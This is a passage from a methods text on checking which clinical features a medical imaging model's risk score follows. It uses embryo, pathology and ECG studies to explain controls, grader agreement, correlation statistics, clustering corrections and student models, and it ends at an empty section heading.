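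The condition about shared biases is easy to forget. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* compares people who had a flu vaccine on odd-numbered dates with people who had one on even-numbered dates. Hardly any bias would differ between the two groups, so passing this test provides little reassurance. The paper also compares rates of ingrown toenails, which there is no known reason for the virus to cause. People who see doctors often will have more toenail problems on record, so this control could expose a bias from frequent visits.

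For medical images, known shortcuts suggest which parameters to test. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions a case where scanner identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly, and others where networks detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. A drain is worth annotating as a suspected shortcut, but it is not a negative control, since patients have drains because of the disease.

Even the clinic or the machine can be related to the outcome for legitimate reasons. Patients' average age ranged from 31.8 to 41.3 across the clinics in Berntsen and colleagues' study, so average scores should differ between clinics even if the network responds only to the embryo. A better control would compare embryos of the same stage and grade, from women of similar age, in different models of incubator.

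Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that a negative control can miss bias when two opposite biases cancel out, and can suggest a bias that is absent when measurement error produces an association. A small sample can also hide a real problem. Researchers should therefore state in advance how large a correlation they will treat as negligible, and include enough cases to detect a larger one. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were addressing and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

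It also helps to include a positive control, a parameter that the score is bound to follow if the data are sound. For embryos, this could be whether development stopped in the first three days. If the score does not follow it, someone has probably matched scores to the wrong embryos.

### Fixing the list before seeing results

Suppose researchers compare a score with 20 independent parameters, none of them related to it, and count any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. The chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one parameter passes and they publish only that result, the model will appear to have learned some biology. If they had published the full list before testing, readers would also know about the 19 that failed.

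The researchers could get a similar result from a single parameter by trying several cut-offs or several subsets of cases. The list should therefore give each parameter's definition and expected direction, the statistic to use, and the cases to include. The researchers should deposit the list in a dated public registry before anyone compares the scores with the annotations.

To claim that a model has learned which features matter, researchers need to know which features its score does not follow, even when the correlations they found are real. Berntsen and colleagues' main results have p-values below 0.0001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them. But their clinics also annotated the time to two cells and the number of pronuclei, which the older KIDScore formula requires, and the paper reports no comparison of iDAScore with either. It also does not mention a list of parameters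 fixed in advance, so readers cannot tell whether anyone tried these comparisons.

By contrast, Adolfsson and Andershed (2018) settled on their parameters before starting *Morphology vs morphokinetics*, a Swedish study of how consistently embryologists annotate. They also reported the parameters with poor agreement.

Long lists of parameters also need a statistical correction. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides*, computed 607 features for each tumour. With a threshold of 0.05, about 30 features would seem related to a given quantity by chance alone. Many of the features overlap, so the team first grouped those that rise and fall together, which left 20 groups across all the cancers. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.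 With 20 tests and a limit of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that falls under its own threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one.

Diao and colleagues also chose which molecular traits to predict only after freezing the networks that measured the features, and they reported the traits they failed to predict.

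### How a parameter can reach training indirectly

A parameter can influence training even if the developers never made it a target, for example through the experts who assign the labels. In *Deep learning-based breast cancer grading and survival analysis on whole-slide histopathology images*, Wetstein, de Jong and colleagues (2022) trained networks to separate high-grade breast tumours from the rest. Pathologists grade these tumours by giving 1 to 3 points each for the appearance of the nuclei, the formation of tubules and the number of dividing cells. A total of 8 or 9 is high grade.

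A tumour with 1 point for dividing cells can total at most 7, so the rule never grades it as high. This applies to 249 of the 706 patients in the development data. A network trained only on the final grade will almost certainly give these tumours lower scores, even though it was never given the number of dividing cells. The labels on iDAScore's discarded embryos could have a similar effect, though the rules behind them are less strict.

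To check whether the labels taught the model a parameter, researchers should find out who assigned the labels, by what rule, and whether a change in the parameter alone could have changed a label. If it could, they can repeat the comparison with a model trained on an outcome that no expert judged, such as survival.

Clinics may also use the parameter to decide which cases enter the training data. In 2020, staff at a hospital in Angers, France, began choosing embryos using time-lapse films and KIDScore (Boucret, Tramon and colleagues, 2021, *Change in the Strategy of Embryo Selection with Time-Lapse System Implementation*). Another team ranked the same embryos by conventional observation. In 77 of the 240 transfers where there was a choice, the two methods differed on at least one embryo. More than half of the 82 embryos involved had an irregularity such as direct cleavage or extra nuclei.

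In another 63 transfers, doctors did not choose among embryos because the patient had only one or two, and they transferred them all. At a clinic like this, the transferred embryos with direct cleavage will come disproportionately from patients with few embryos, who may have a lower chance of pregnancy for other reasons. A network trained on the results could link direct cleavage with failure more strongly than the biology justifies.

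Researchers can look for this by comparing how common the parameter is among the selected cases and among all available cases. They can also train on data from clinics that selected in another way. The clinic in Örebro, Sweden, that Adolfsson and Andershed studied filmed its embryos but chose among them by the blastocyst's appearance, so it transferred some embryos that a timing-based formula would have rejected. If a network trained only on data from such clinics still produces outputs that follow the timings, selection by timing cannot be the reason. Berntsen and colleagues could not make this comparison because their data do not record how the clinics chose each embryo.

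A model can also be taught a parameter through an extra output. Developers sometimes train a network to predict several things at once because this can improve its main prediction. Wetstein and colleagues compared a network trained on grade alone with one that also predicted the three component scores. In the second network, the outputs shared every layer except the last. Agreement with pathologists rose from 0.54 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team chose the network with the extra outputs, though the difference could easily be noise, since there were 142 validation cases and each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.1.

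Anyone who examined only that network's grade output might not realise that the number of dividing cells had also been a training target. Researchers can find every target in the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. If the developers also trained a version without the extra outputs, researchers can run the check on both versions. Even the grade-only version of this network would still have had some expert teaching, because its label is the sum of the components.

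Finally, many image models start from a network already trained on images and their written reports. Such training can teach the network any finding that radiologists routinely name. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, for example, describes a radiology model trained on about six million image-report instances, along with descriptions altered in a clinically important way. It also cites CheXzero, an earlier network that reached expert-level detection by learning from reports, without separate annotations.

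Researchers who build a risk score on a network pretrained on images and their reports should search the reports for the parameter's name and its synonyms. If the reports are private, the researchers can test whether the network matches a phrase such as "enlarged heart" to the right images. They could also repeat the check with a similar network pretrained on images alone.

These routes undermine the claim that the model learned the parameter's importance without help, but the correlation between its score and the parameter is still real.

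### Where annotations come from

Expert grades are the obvious way to check whether a model agrees with clinical practice, but they take time and vary from person to person. Measurement software is more consistent because it applies the same rule to every case, but it also repeats the same mistakes. Other neural networks can also do the annotation, which makes it possible to measure things that nobody could count by hand.

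Diao and colleagues, from the company PathAI and several academic centres, did this for five types of cancer. Pathologists marked more than 1.4 million cells and 200,000 regions of tissue on microscope slides. The team trained networks on these marks, then used the networks to label the cells and tissue on 2,826 slides. Software turned the labels into the 607 features, which include the density of lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) in the cancer tissue and the area of dead tissue. The team used the features to predict molecular traits, but other researchers could compare them with the scores of a separate model.

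To test the cell counts, five pathologists counted cells in 250 small squares of tissue. The networks' counts correlated with the pathologists' median at above 0.8 for cancer cells and lymphocytes, but only about 0.4 to 0.7 for plasma cells, macrophages and fibroblasts. The pathologists' counts agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the networks' counts. Part of the difficulty is the stain, which makes macrophages particularly hard to recognise. The networks also misclassified some muscle cells in stomach tumours as fibroblasts, so a score that seems to follow fibroblast density in those tumours might partly be following muscle.

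A network's errors can be more misleading than a person's random errors, because the model being examined may make the same ones. If a darker stain makes the annotating network count too many lymphocytes and also raises the examined model's score, the count and the score will correlate even if the number of lymphocytes has no effect on the score. Pathologists can test for this by counting lymphocytes in a random sample of the auditing dataset and checking whether the score also follows their counts.

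### Agreement between graders and blinding

Before comparing a score with expert grades, researchers need to know how well the experts agree with one another. Simple percentages can be misleading, because two people who give nearly every embryo an A will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then

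κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose two embryologists agree on 80 of 100 blastocysts, and each gives an A to 70 and a B to 30. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each had given an A to 90, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

Kappa suits categories such as A, B and C. For measurements such as times in hours, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between cases. If real differences between embryos contribute a variance of 9 and disagreement between graders adds 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.9. In a more uniform set of embryos, where real differences contribute a variance of only 1, the same graders would get 0.5.

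Adolfsson and Andershed had two embryologists annotate 99 transferred blastocysts twice, two months apart. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is closely related to Cohen's.

| Feature | Measure | Agreement between embryologists |
|---|---|---|
| Trophectoderm grade | Kappa | 0.706 |
| Expansion grade | Kappa | 0.670 |
| Inner cell mass grade | Kappa | 0.542 |
| Time to two cells (t2) | Intraclass correlation | 0.997 |
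| Time to eight cells (t8) | Intraclass correlation | 0.810 |
| Time to full blastocyst (tB) | Intraclass correlation | 0.952 |

Given these figures, inconsistent grading might also partly explain a result from Rome, where iDAScore correlated more strongly with the trophectoderm grade than with the inner cell mass grade. Embryologists grade the inner cell mass less consistently, and disagreement between graders usually weakens a correlation.

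Agreement can be low even when people label carefully. In Adolfsson and Andershed's study, embryologists recorded whether any cell had more than one nucleus at the four-cell stage. Each was fairly consistent with their own earlier answers (average kappa 0.711), but they agreed poorly with each other (0.395), probably because they were applying different rules.

A numerical rule can help embryologists agree. When the embryologists used software and a limit of 20% difference in diameter to judge whether the first two cells were even in size, their kappa was 0.785. For cell size on day 2, the median kappa was 0.54 in *Intra- and inter-observer analysis in the morphological assessment of early-stage embryos* and 0.32 in the multicentre *Intra- and interobserver analysis in the morphological assessment of early stage embryos*. The studies differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole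 gap.

Graders should also not see the model's score. An embryologist who is undecided between A and B may choose A if the screen shows a score of 9.2, and the comparison will then partly measure the score's influence on the embryologist. Cimadomo et al. avoided this by calculating the scores after grading. He et al. do not mention blinding, and their system scored embryos automatically throughout culture, so whoever annotated the timings may have seen the scores.

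Knowing the outcome can have a similar effect, because a grader who knows that an embryo implanted may judge it more favourably. Adolfsson and Andershed hid both the outcome and the earlier annotations from their embryologists.

### Missing annotations

Berntsen and colleagues had annotations for 52,893 of their 115,832 embryos (46%). One clinic had annotated 85% of its embryos and another only 24 of 5,773. The embryos with enough annotations to calculate KIDScore were also harder to sort, with iDAScore reaching an AUC of 0.92 among them compared with 0.95 for the whole test set. This may be because staff had less reason to annotate embryos that were obviously failing.

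Some annotations are missing because the event never happened. Two embryologists in Adolfsson and Andershed's study annotated 110 embryos of all qualities. Both recorded a time to two cells for 109 of them, but a time to full blastocyst (tB) for only 40. Any comparison of a score with tB therefore leaves out embryos that never became blastocysts. Filling the gaps with an average time would be wrong, because those embryos have no tB. It is better to treat the stage an embryo reached as a separate parameter and to report the number of cases in each comparison.

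Laboratory procedure can also affect what gets recorded. In the main Örebro sample, both embryologists could time the appearance of the pronuclei in only 50 of 99 embryos. The clinic injected sperm into 50 of the eggs and put those straight into the time-lapse incubator, while the other 49 spent their first night in an ordinary one. Most of the missing times probably belong to those 49. If so, comparing a score with this timing would mainly cover embryos from sperm injection, which clinics often use when the man's sperm is poor.

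Agreement between graders may not carry over from one group of cases to another either. For the time to seven cells, Adolfsson and Andershed's intraclass correlation was 0.934 among the transferred blastocysts and 0.757 among the embryos of all qualities. He and colleagues timed only the top-graded embryos that doctors transferred, so their results may not apply to the other embryos from the same treatments, which a clinic has to compare when it chooses.

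Because iDAScore needs no annotations, researchers can calculate it for both graded and ungraded embryos and compare the two groups' scores, outcomes and patient ages. If the groups differ, embryologists can grade a random sample of the ungraded embryos to see whether the correlation holds for them too.

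## Measuring how closely the score follows a parameter

Once researchers have scores and annotations for the same cases, they should plot one against the other. Miot (2018), in *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, recommends doing this before calculating any statistic, because the shape of the plot determines which one is suitable.

### Choosing the statistic

| Annotated parameter | Example | Suitable statistic | What it can miss |
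|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, with points near a straight line | Artery width | Pearson's *r* | Curves; one odd case can distort it |
| Measurement, with a bend but a constant direction | Time to blastocyst | Spearman's ρ | U-shapes; the size of the differences |
| Ordered grade | Trophectoderm A, B or C | Kendall's τ-b or Spearman's ρ | U-shapes; the size of the differences |
| Yes-or-no feature | Direct cleavage | Standardised difference in means, or AUC | Subgroups in which the feature acts differently |

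If *x* is a case's parameter, *y* is its score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, Pearson's coefficient is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

Cases far from both averages contribute most to the sums in Pearson's *r*. For example, *r* is zero for four cases with values (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), but adding a fifth case at (10, 10) raises it to 0.98. Pearson's *r* also understates the strength of curved relationships. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* illustrates this with points on a curve where *y* always rises with *x* but *r* is only 0.78.

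Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks. When no values tie, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a case's two ranks and *n* is the number of cases. It equals 1 for the rising curve, and the case at (10, 10) raises it only to 0.56. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it, whereas Pearson's *r* can differ between a probability and its logarithm. However, ranks ignore the distance between scores, so if three patients have neighbouring scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, the two gaps count equally.

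Neither coefficient detects a U-shape. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 to patients with heart rates of 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120. Both coefficients are zero, although heart rate determines the risk exactly. A plot would show the relationship, and so would a regression that includes the squared distance from 80 beats per minute. In this example, adding that term raises the variance explained from 0 to 100%.

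For grades such as A, B and C, Pearson's *r* requires numbers, and nobody knows whether the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C. Kendall's τ-b avoids the problem by counting pairs of cases:

τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂)].

*C* is the number of pairs in which the better grade has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower score. *T*₁ is the number of pairs that tie only on grade, and *T*₂ is the number that tie only on score. Suppose two A embryos score 8.1 and 6.9, two B embryos 7.2 and 5.0, and two C embryos 5.5 and 3.8. Of the 12 pairs with different grades, 10 are in the expected order and 2 are not. Another 3 pairs tie on grade, so τ-b is 8/√(15 × 12), or about 0.60. A perfect ordering would reach only 0.89 here, because embryos with the same grade have different scores. Without ties, as Miot explains, a coefficient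 of 0.60 means 80% of pairs agree in order and 20% disagree.

For a yes-or-no feature, the standardised difference is the average score with the feature minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The same calculation works for any two grades. In the Rome clinic's data, average scores for inner cell mass grades A and C differed by 3.1 points. The standard deviation was about 1.6, so the standardised difference was about 1.9. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. Calculating the AUC directly from the scores doesn't require that assumption, but the AUC stays at 1.0 once the groups no longer overlap, however far apart they are.

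These two measures are better than a correlation for rare features. Suppose a feature raises the score by one standard deviation. If half of the cases have it, Pearson's *r* between the score and the feature (coded as 0 or 1) is 0.45. If only 2% have it, *r* is 0.14, even though the feature raises the score by the same amount.

### Two comparisons in cancer pathology

Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same statistics in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*. Their group had trained a network to predict survival from stained slides of bowel tumours, without specifying which features to look for. They compared its risk scores with pathologists' findings in more than 4,000 patients from Germany, Australia and the United States, using rank tests for groups and Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient for measurements.

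Risk scores were higher in almost all of the four cohorts for tumours that were high-grade, had grown deeper into or through the bowel wall, or had spread to lymph nodes. In the two cohorts where the team tested it, scores were also higher for tumours whose cells directly touched fat at the invading edge (p < 0.0001). Pathologists do not routinely record contact with fat, but earlier research had linked it to poor survival. The slides do not directly show whether the lymph nodes contain cancer, so Reitsam and colleagues suggest that the score reflects other patterns associated with lymph node spread. The largest cohort, of 2,281 patients, also supplied the model's training data, so the other three provide better evidence.

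In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) used experts' descriptions instead of existing annotations. They trained networks to predict from ordinary breast cancer slides whether the tumour carried each of three receptors that guide treatment. They then used a separate network to group small patches of tumour into 25 clusters by appearance. Five pathologists, who did not know the predictions, described ten patches from each cluster.

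Ten clusters had high predictions for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors and low predictions for HER2. They contained mostly low- and intermediate-grade tumour. Six clusters had low predictions for all three receptors, and several of these contained higher-grade tumour with many inflammatory cells. Both patterns fit known biology. But the networks mostly predicted that mucus-producing tumours lacked the oestrogen and progesterone receptors, while earlier studies found that most such tumours have them. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included too few of these tumours. Such a disagreement is useful because it identifies a kind of tumour for which clinicians should be wary of the predictions.

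The clusters show general patterns, but not how closely the predictions follow any one feature. Each contained between 900 and 3,000 patches, and the pathologists described only ten of the most typical. To calculate a coefficient, they would need to grade individual patches chosen at random.

### Effect size and significance

With 5,000 independent cases, a Pearson correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.0004. But the parameter explains only 0.25% of the variance in the score, which is the square of the correlation. Among the 1,636 graded blastocysts in the Vitrolife study, a correlation of about 0.10 would have been enough for p < 0.0001.

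Confidence intervals are more informative. The usual method converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.45 and 100 cases, *z* is 0.485 and its standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.59, so the parameter could explain from 8% to 35% of the variance in the score.

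Reitsam and colleagues had measurements of necrosis, or dead tissue, for 107 tumours. The correlation between necrosis and the risk score had a p-value of 0.038, which implies a coefficient of about 0.20 for a sample of that size. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.38, so the relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to moderately strong.

Researchers label the same correlation differently. *Predicting placenta accreta spectrum antenatally*, a study of placentas that grow too deeply into the uterus, compares a score built from MRI texture with dark bands in the placenta. It calls correlations of 0.35 to 0.38 moderate, but they are weak on Miot's scale. The bands explain 12% to 15% of the variance in the score, and reporting that percentage avoids the disagreement over labels.

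### Noise in the grades

In 1904, Charles Spearman worked out how much measurement errors, such as inconsistent grading, weaken a correlation. If the errors in the two measurements are independent of each other and of the true values,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*).

The grades' reliability here is the intraclass correlation between graders. Suppose it is 0.6. A network normally gives the same score each time it receives the same image, so the score's reliability is 1 if the question concerns that particular image. An observed correlation of 0.45 then corresponds to 0.45/√0.6, or about 0.58, without grading noise. The interval for 100 cases also widens, from 0.28–0.59 to about 0.36–0.77, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliability.

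*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) emphasises that collecting more cases narrows the interval but does not remove the bias. Having two people grade each case helps more. If their errors are independent, averaging their grades raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and the expected correlation from 0.45 to 0.50.

Researchers should report the observed correlation alongside the corrected one, because the correction can produce impossible values. For example, an observed correlation of 0.80 with an estimated reliability of 0.6 gives a corrected correlation of 1.03.

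The correction also fails when the same error affects both measurements, as in the earlier example, where a darker stain raises both the lymphocyte count and the score. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared errors can inflate a correlation or reverse its sign. Suppose the true correlation is zero, and shared and independent errors each add a quarter of the true variance to each measurement. The observed correlation will be 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, and dividing it by the square root of the reliability would move it further from zero. Graders and models usually look at the same image, which can introduce shared errors. Researchers can test for these by having experts grade a second, independent image of each case.

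### Restricted and stretched ranges

A correlation also depends on how much the cases differ. If researchers keep only cases within a narrow range of the parameter, *r* falls even when the parameter affects the score exactly as before. Suppose the points scatter evenly around a straight line, and let *u* be the parameter's standard deviation among the selected cases divided by its standard deviation among all cases. Then

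selected *r* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

A correlation of 0.60 among all embryos falls to 0.35 if selection halves the spread. Selection probably weakened the correlations in the Guangdong study, which included only top-graded embryos. Score and timing may be more strongly related among all the embryos a clinic has to choose from, but the formula isn't enough to confirm that, because rejected embryos may not follow the same line as selected ones. Miot warns against extending a correlation to a different range or population.

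Including many obvious failures has the opposite effect, as does looking only at extremes. Reitsam and colleagues reviewed the 20 tumours with the highest scores and the 20 with the lowest in each cohort, and found strong associations with high grade, contact with fat and small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour. If a feature had a correlation of only 0.2 with the score across all 2,281 tumours in the largest cohort, and both had bell-shaped distributions, the correlation among the 40 extreme tumours would be about 0.49. Such a review is a good way to find features worth measuring, but it exaggerates how closely the score follows them in ordinary cases.

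It therefore helps to also report the slope, such as how many points the score falls for each extra hour of development. If the relationship is a straight line, selecting cases by the parameter doesn't change the slope on average.

### Cases from the same patient or clinic

Standard formulas for p-values and intervals assume that the cases are independent. Embryos from the same patient share parents and laboratory conditions, so five of them provide less information than five from different patients. *Design effect* is the factor by which this reduces the effective sample. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies the usual formula to electrodes implanted in the same patient:

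design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of cases per patient and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is here the share of variation that lies between patients. With 500 embryos in groups of five and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The effective sample is 500/2.2, or about 227. For a correlation of 0.45, the 95% interval widens from 0.38–0.52 to 0.34–0.55.

This calculation suits a parameter that is the same for all of a patient's embryos, such as the woman's age. If the parameter also varies within patients, the loss of effective sample size is usually smaller. A rough correction is to use the product of the score's ICC and the parameter's ICC in the design effect. If both ICCs are 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.09 = 1.36, and the effective sample size is about 368.

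Regression software can calculate standard errors that account for clusters such as patients or clinics. These corrections work well with many clusters, but Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that with few clusters, the confidence intervals are still too narrow and too many results appear significant. A study with thousands of patients from four hospitals has only four clusters at the hospital level.

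A permutation test is often a better choice. Researchers calculate the correlation, then shuffle the parameter's values among the cases to break any real link with the score and calculate it again, repeating the shuffle thousands of times. If 23 of 9,999 shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (23 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0024.

The shuffle has to account for which embryos come from the same patient. For a feature that differs between embryos, researchers can shuffle its values within each patient's set of embryos. This tests whether the score follows the feature when a clinic is choosing among one patient's embryos. Patients with a single embryo don't contribute to this test. For the woman's age, researchers should swap ages between patients at the same clinic who have equal numbers of embryos, so that all of a patient's embryos receive the same new age.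 Shuffling ages freely among embryos would treat each embryo as an independent case and make the p-value too small.

Researchers should also calculate the correlation separately for each clinic. If one clinic has sharper cameras that raise the scores and embryologists who grade generously, combining its data with another clinic's can create a correlation that exists in neither. Using a rank correlation such as Spearman's doesn't solve this. *Context-dependent correlations mislead transcriptomic network inference in bulk and single-cell data*, a paper on gene activity, found that correlations reversed within subgroups about as often with Spearman's coefficient as with Pearson's.

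### Testing several parameters

The Bonferroni method is a stricter alternative to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing 20 parameters requires p < 0.0025 instead of p < 0.05. With 100 independent cases, this raises the smallest significant correlation from about 0.20 to 0.30. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, but it misses more real relationships than Benjamini–Hochberg.

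In their bowel cancer study, Reitsam and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the tissue measurements with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Only necrosis had an unadjusted p-value below 0.05. Its adjusted value, or q-value, was 0.150, about four times the original, as expected for the smallest of four p-values. They call this a trend in the results section, but in the abstract they list necrosis among the features associated with the score, without that qualification. The correlation, about 0.20 in 107 tumours, is a reason to measure necrosis in the other cohorts but does not yet establish an association.

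Permutation can also handle parameters that overlap, such as the times an embryo reaches successive stages. Researchers keep each case's parameters together as a set, shuffle the sets among cases, and record the strongest correlation from each shuffle. A correlation in the original data is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds the strongest one in at least 95% of shuffles. Because each set stays intact, the correction for 20 nearly identical timings is less strict than it would be for 20 separate tests.

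### Splitting the score into high and low

Many studies divide cases into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and compare their features, which discards information. An embryo that scores 5.8 may be grouped with one that scores 9.0 and separated from one that scores 5.7. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as throwing away a third of the data. If scores follow a bell curve, a median split lowers a correlation of 0.45 to about 0.36. Uneven groups lose more information. Dividing day-3 embryos into groups of 27 and 75, as in the Guangdong study, is equivalent to losing about 45% of the cases.

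Reitsam and colleagues analysed 349 tumours using the continuous score, then using scores divided into high and low. In the continuous analysis, spread to the lymph nodes was associated with higher risk after accounting for tumour depth and contact with fat (p = 0.038). In the high/low analysis, the p-value rose to 0.073. Someone who saw only the high/low analysis might conclude that the score is unrelated to lymph node status.

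Splitting a parameter into two groups also hides the shape of its relationship with the score, because two averages cannot show whether the score rises steadily or levels off. Choosing the cut-off with the smallest p-value is worse, because it also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Altman and Royston prefer to keep variables continuous. If a table requires groups, using four or five loses relatively little information. When a clinic acts on a fixed cut-off, researchers can report results at that cut-off as well as the continuous analysis.

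### When there is no significant association

A parameter may be related to the score even if their correlation is not significant. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the sample size calculation had called for 1,800. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

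In a similar example, *Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* (Sau, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sorted people into groups using a network's internal features of their heart tracings, and compared death rates. Among British civil servants, one group had a 54% higher death rate from non-cardiovascular causes than the reference group, and a 72% higher rate from cardiovascular causes. Only the smaller increase was statistically significant (p = 0.032, against p = 0.09 for the larger), because it was based on 114 deaths and the larger on 48.

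In the bowel cancer study, the proportion of supporting tissue (stroma) did not correlate significantly with the risk score. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a study of 107 tumours will miss a true correlation of 0.2 almost half the time. To argue that a relationship is negligible, researchers should show that the whole confidence interval lies within a limit they set in advance. For a limit of 0.1, this takes about 385 independent cases even if the observed correlation is zero.

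Reitsam and colleagues also found no significant association between the score and subtypes based on gene activity. They take this as a sign that the score captures partly independent information about prognosis. But in the 244 patients with complete data, the subtypes did not predict outcomes, so the comparison cannot show whether the score would add anything in patients for whom the subtypes do predict outcomes.

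Even a precise correlation of zero does not show that the model ignores a parameter. The model may respond to it only in a small subgroup, or a correlated feature may offset its effect. Suppose a model adds one point for each unit of feature A and subtracts two for each unit of feature B, and cases with one more unit of A have on average half a unit more of B. The two effects cancel, so the score does not vary with A on average, but changing A alone in any image would still change the score.

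Reitsam and colleagues tested one possible case of cancelling. They found no significant difference in risk scores between mucus-producing bowel tumours and others in the two cohorts where they made the comparison. Mucus-producing tumours often have a DNA repair fault called microsatellite instability, and tumours with that fault were more common in the low-risk group in the two largest cohorts. The fault could therefore have hidden a link between mucus and high risk. When the team compared only tumours without the fault, they again found no significant difference (p = 0.69 and p = 0.59). This makes cancelling by the fault less likely, although p-values alone do not show how large a difference could have gone undetected.

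## How much of the score known features explain together

Correlations for separate features can't be added up, because the features overlap. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the score, so each explains 36% of its variance. If they also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, together they explain 40%, not 72%. To find out how much a whole list of features explains, researchers fit a student model, a simple model that predicts another model's scores from those features.

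### Fitting a student model

1. Run the original model on the auditing dataset and record its score for every case.
2. Divide the cases into two parts, keeping all of a patient's cases in the same part.
3. On the first part, fit the student to predict the scores from all the features at once.
4. On the second part, compare the student's predictions with the original model's scores.

The student learns to predict the original network's score rather than the outcome. A model fitted to outcomes such as strokes would show how well the features predict those outcomes, which doesn't depend on what the original network learned.

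If *y* is the original model's score for a held-out case, *ŷ* is the student's prediction and *ȳ* is the average score among the held-out cases, then

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

For example, four held-out patients have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the student predicts 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35. The squared errors add up to 0.01. The squared distances from the average score, 0.25, add up to 0.05, so R² is 0.80. A student that always predicted the average would have an R² of zero, and a worse one would have a negative R².

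The held-out cases are necessary because a student model with many features can fit chance patterns. Fifty columns of random numbers will explain about 25% (50/199) of the variance in the 200 scores used for fitting, but none of the variance in new cases.

Researchers usually start with a linear student, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It cannot represent a U-shaped relationship, or a feature that matters only when another is present. A non-linear student, such as a small neural network, can represent both. If it explains more of the score than the linear student does, the score depends on the features in ways that a weighted sum can't capture.

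### Two electrocardiogram networks

Attia and colleagues used this design on their age and sex networks. They randomly selected 100,000 ECGs from Mayo Clinic records, excluding those used to train the networks. They fitted the students on half and tested them on the other half. The features were the 245 measurements described earlier, which software takes from an averaged heartbeat. The linear student was an ordinary regression, and the non-linear one was a network with two layers of 128 and 64 units.

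| Network | R², linear student | R², non-linear student |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.571 | 0.702 |
| Sex | 0.494 | 0.685 |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The discussion section swaps the two non-linear figures, but the gain of 13.1 percentage points reported for age fits only the version in the table.

With an R² of 0.702, the student's estimates can still differ greatly from the network's for individual patients. If the network's age estimates had a standard deviation of 14 years, the student's typical error would be 14 × √0.298, or about 7.6 years.

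The non-linear student gained about 19 points for sex, more than it did for age. Part of this gain may come from the scale of the output. The sex network gives the probability that a patient is male, and such probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1, which a weighted sum reproduces poorly. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that linear models tend to be less suited to yes-or-no tasks. Fitting the linear student to the logarithm of the odds would show how much of the gain remains without this scale effect.

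A student's estimates can also match a network's partly because both correlate with the outcome. For example, the age network might rely entirely on some part of the signal that none of the 245 measurements describes, while its estimates and those of a formula built from the measurements each have a correlation of 0.8 with actual age. If the two made unrelated errors, their estimates would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so the measurements would explain about 41% of the variance in the network's output even though the network used none of them.

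The best single measurement explained 13% of the variance in patients' ages, but Attia and colleagues do not report how much all 245 measurements explain together. A stricter test would fit the student model to differences in score among patients of the same age. If the measurements can predict which 50-year-olds receive an estimate of 60, that cannot be because both the measurements and the estimates vary with age.

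### What the unexplained part could be

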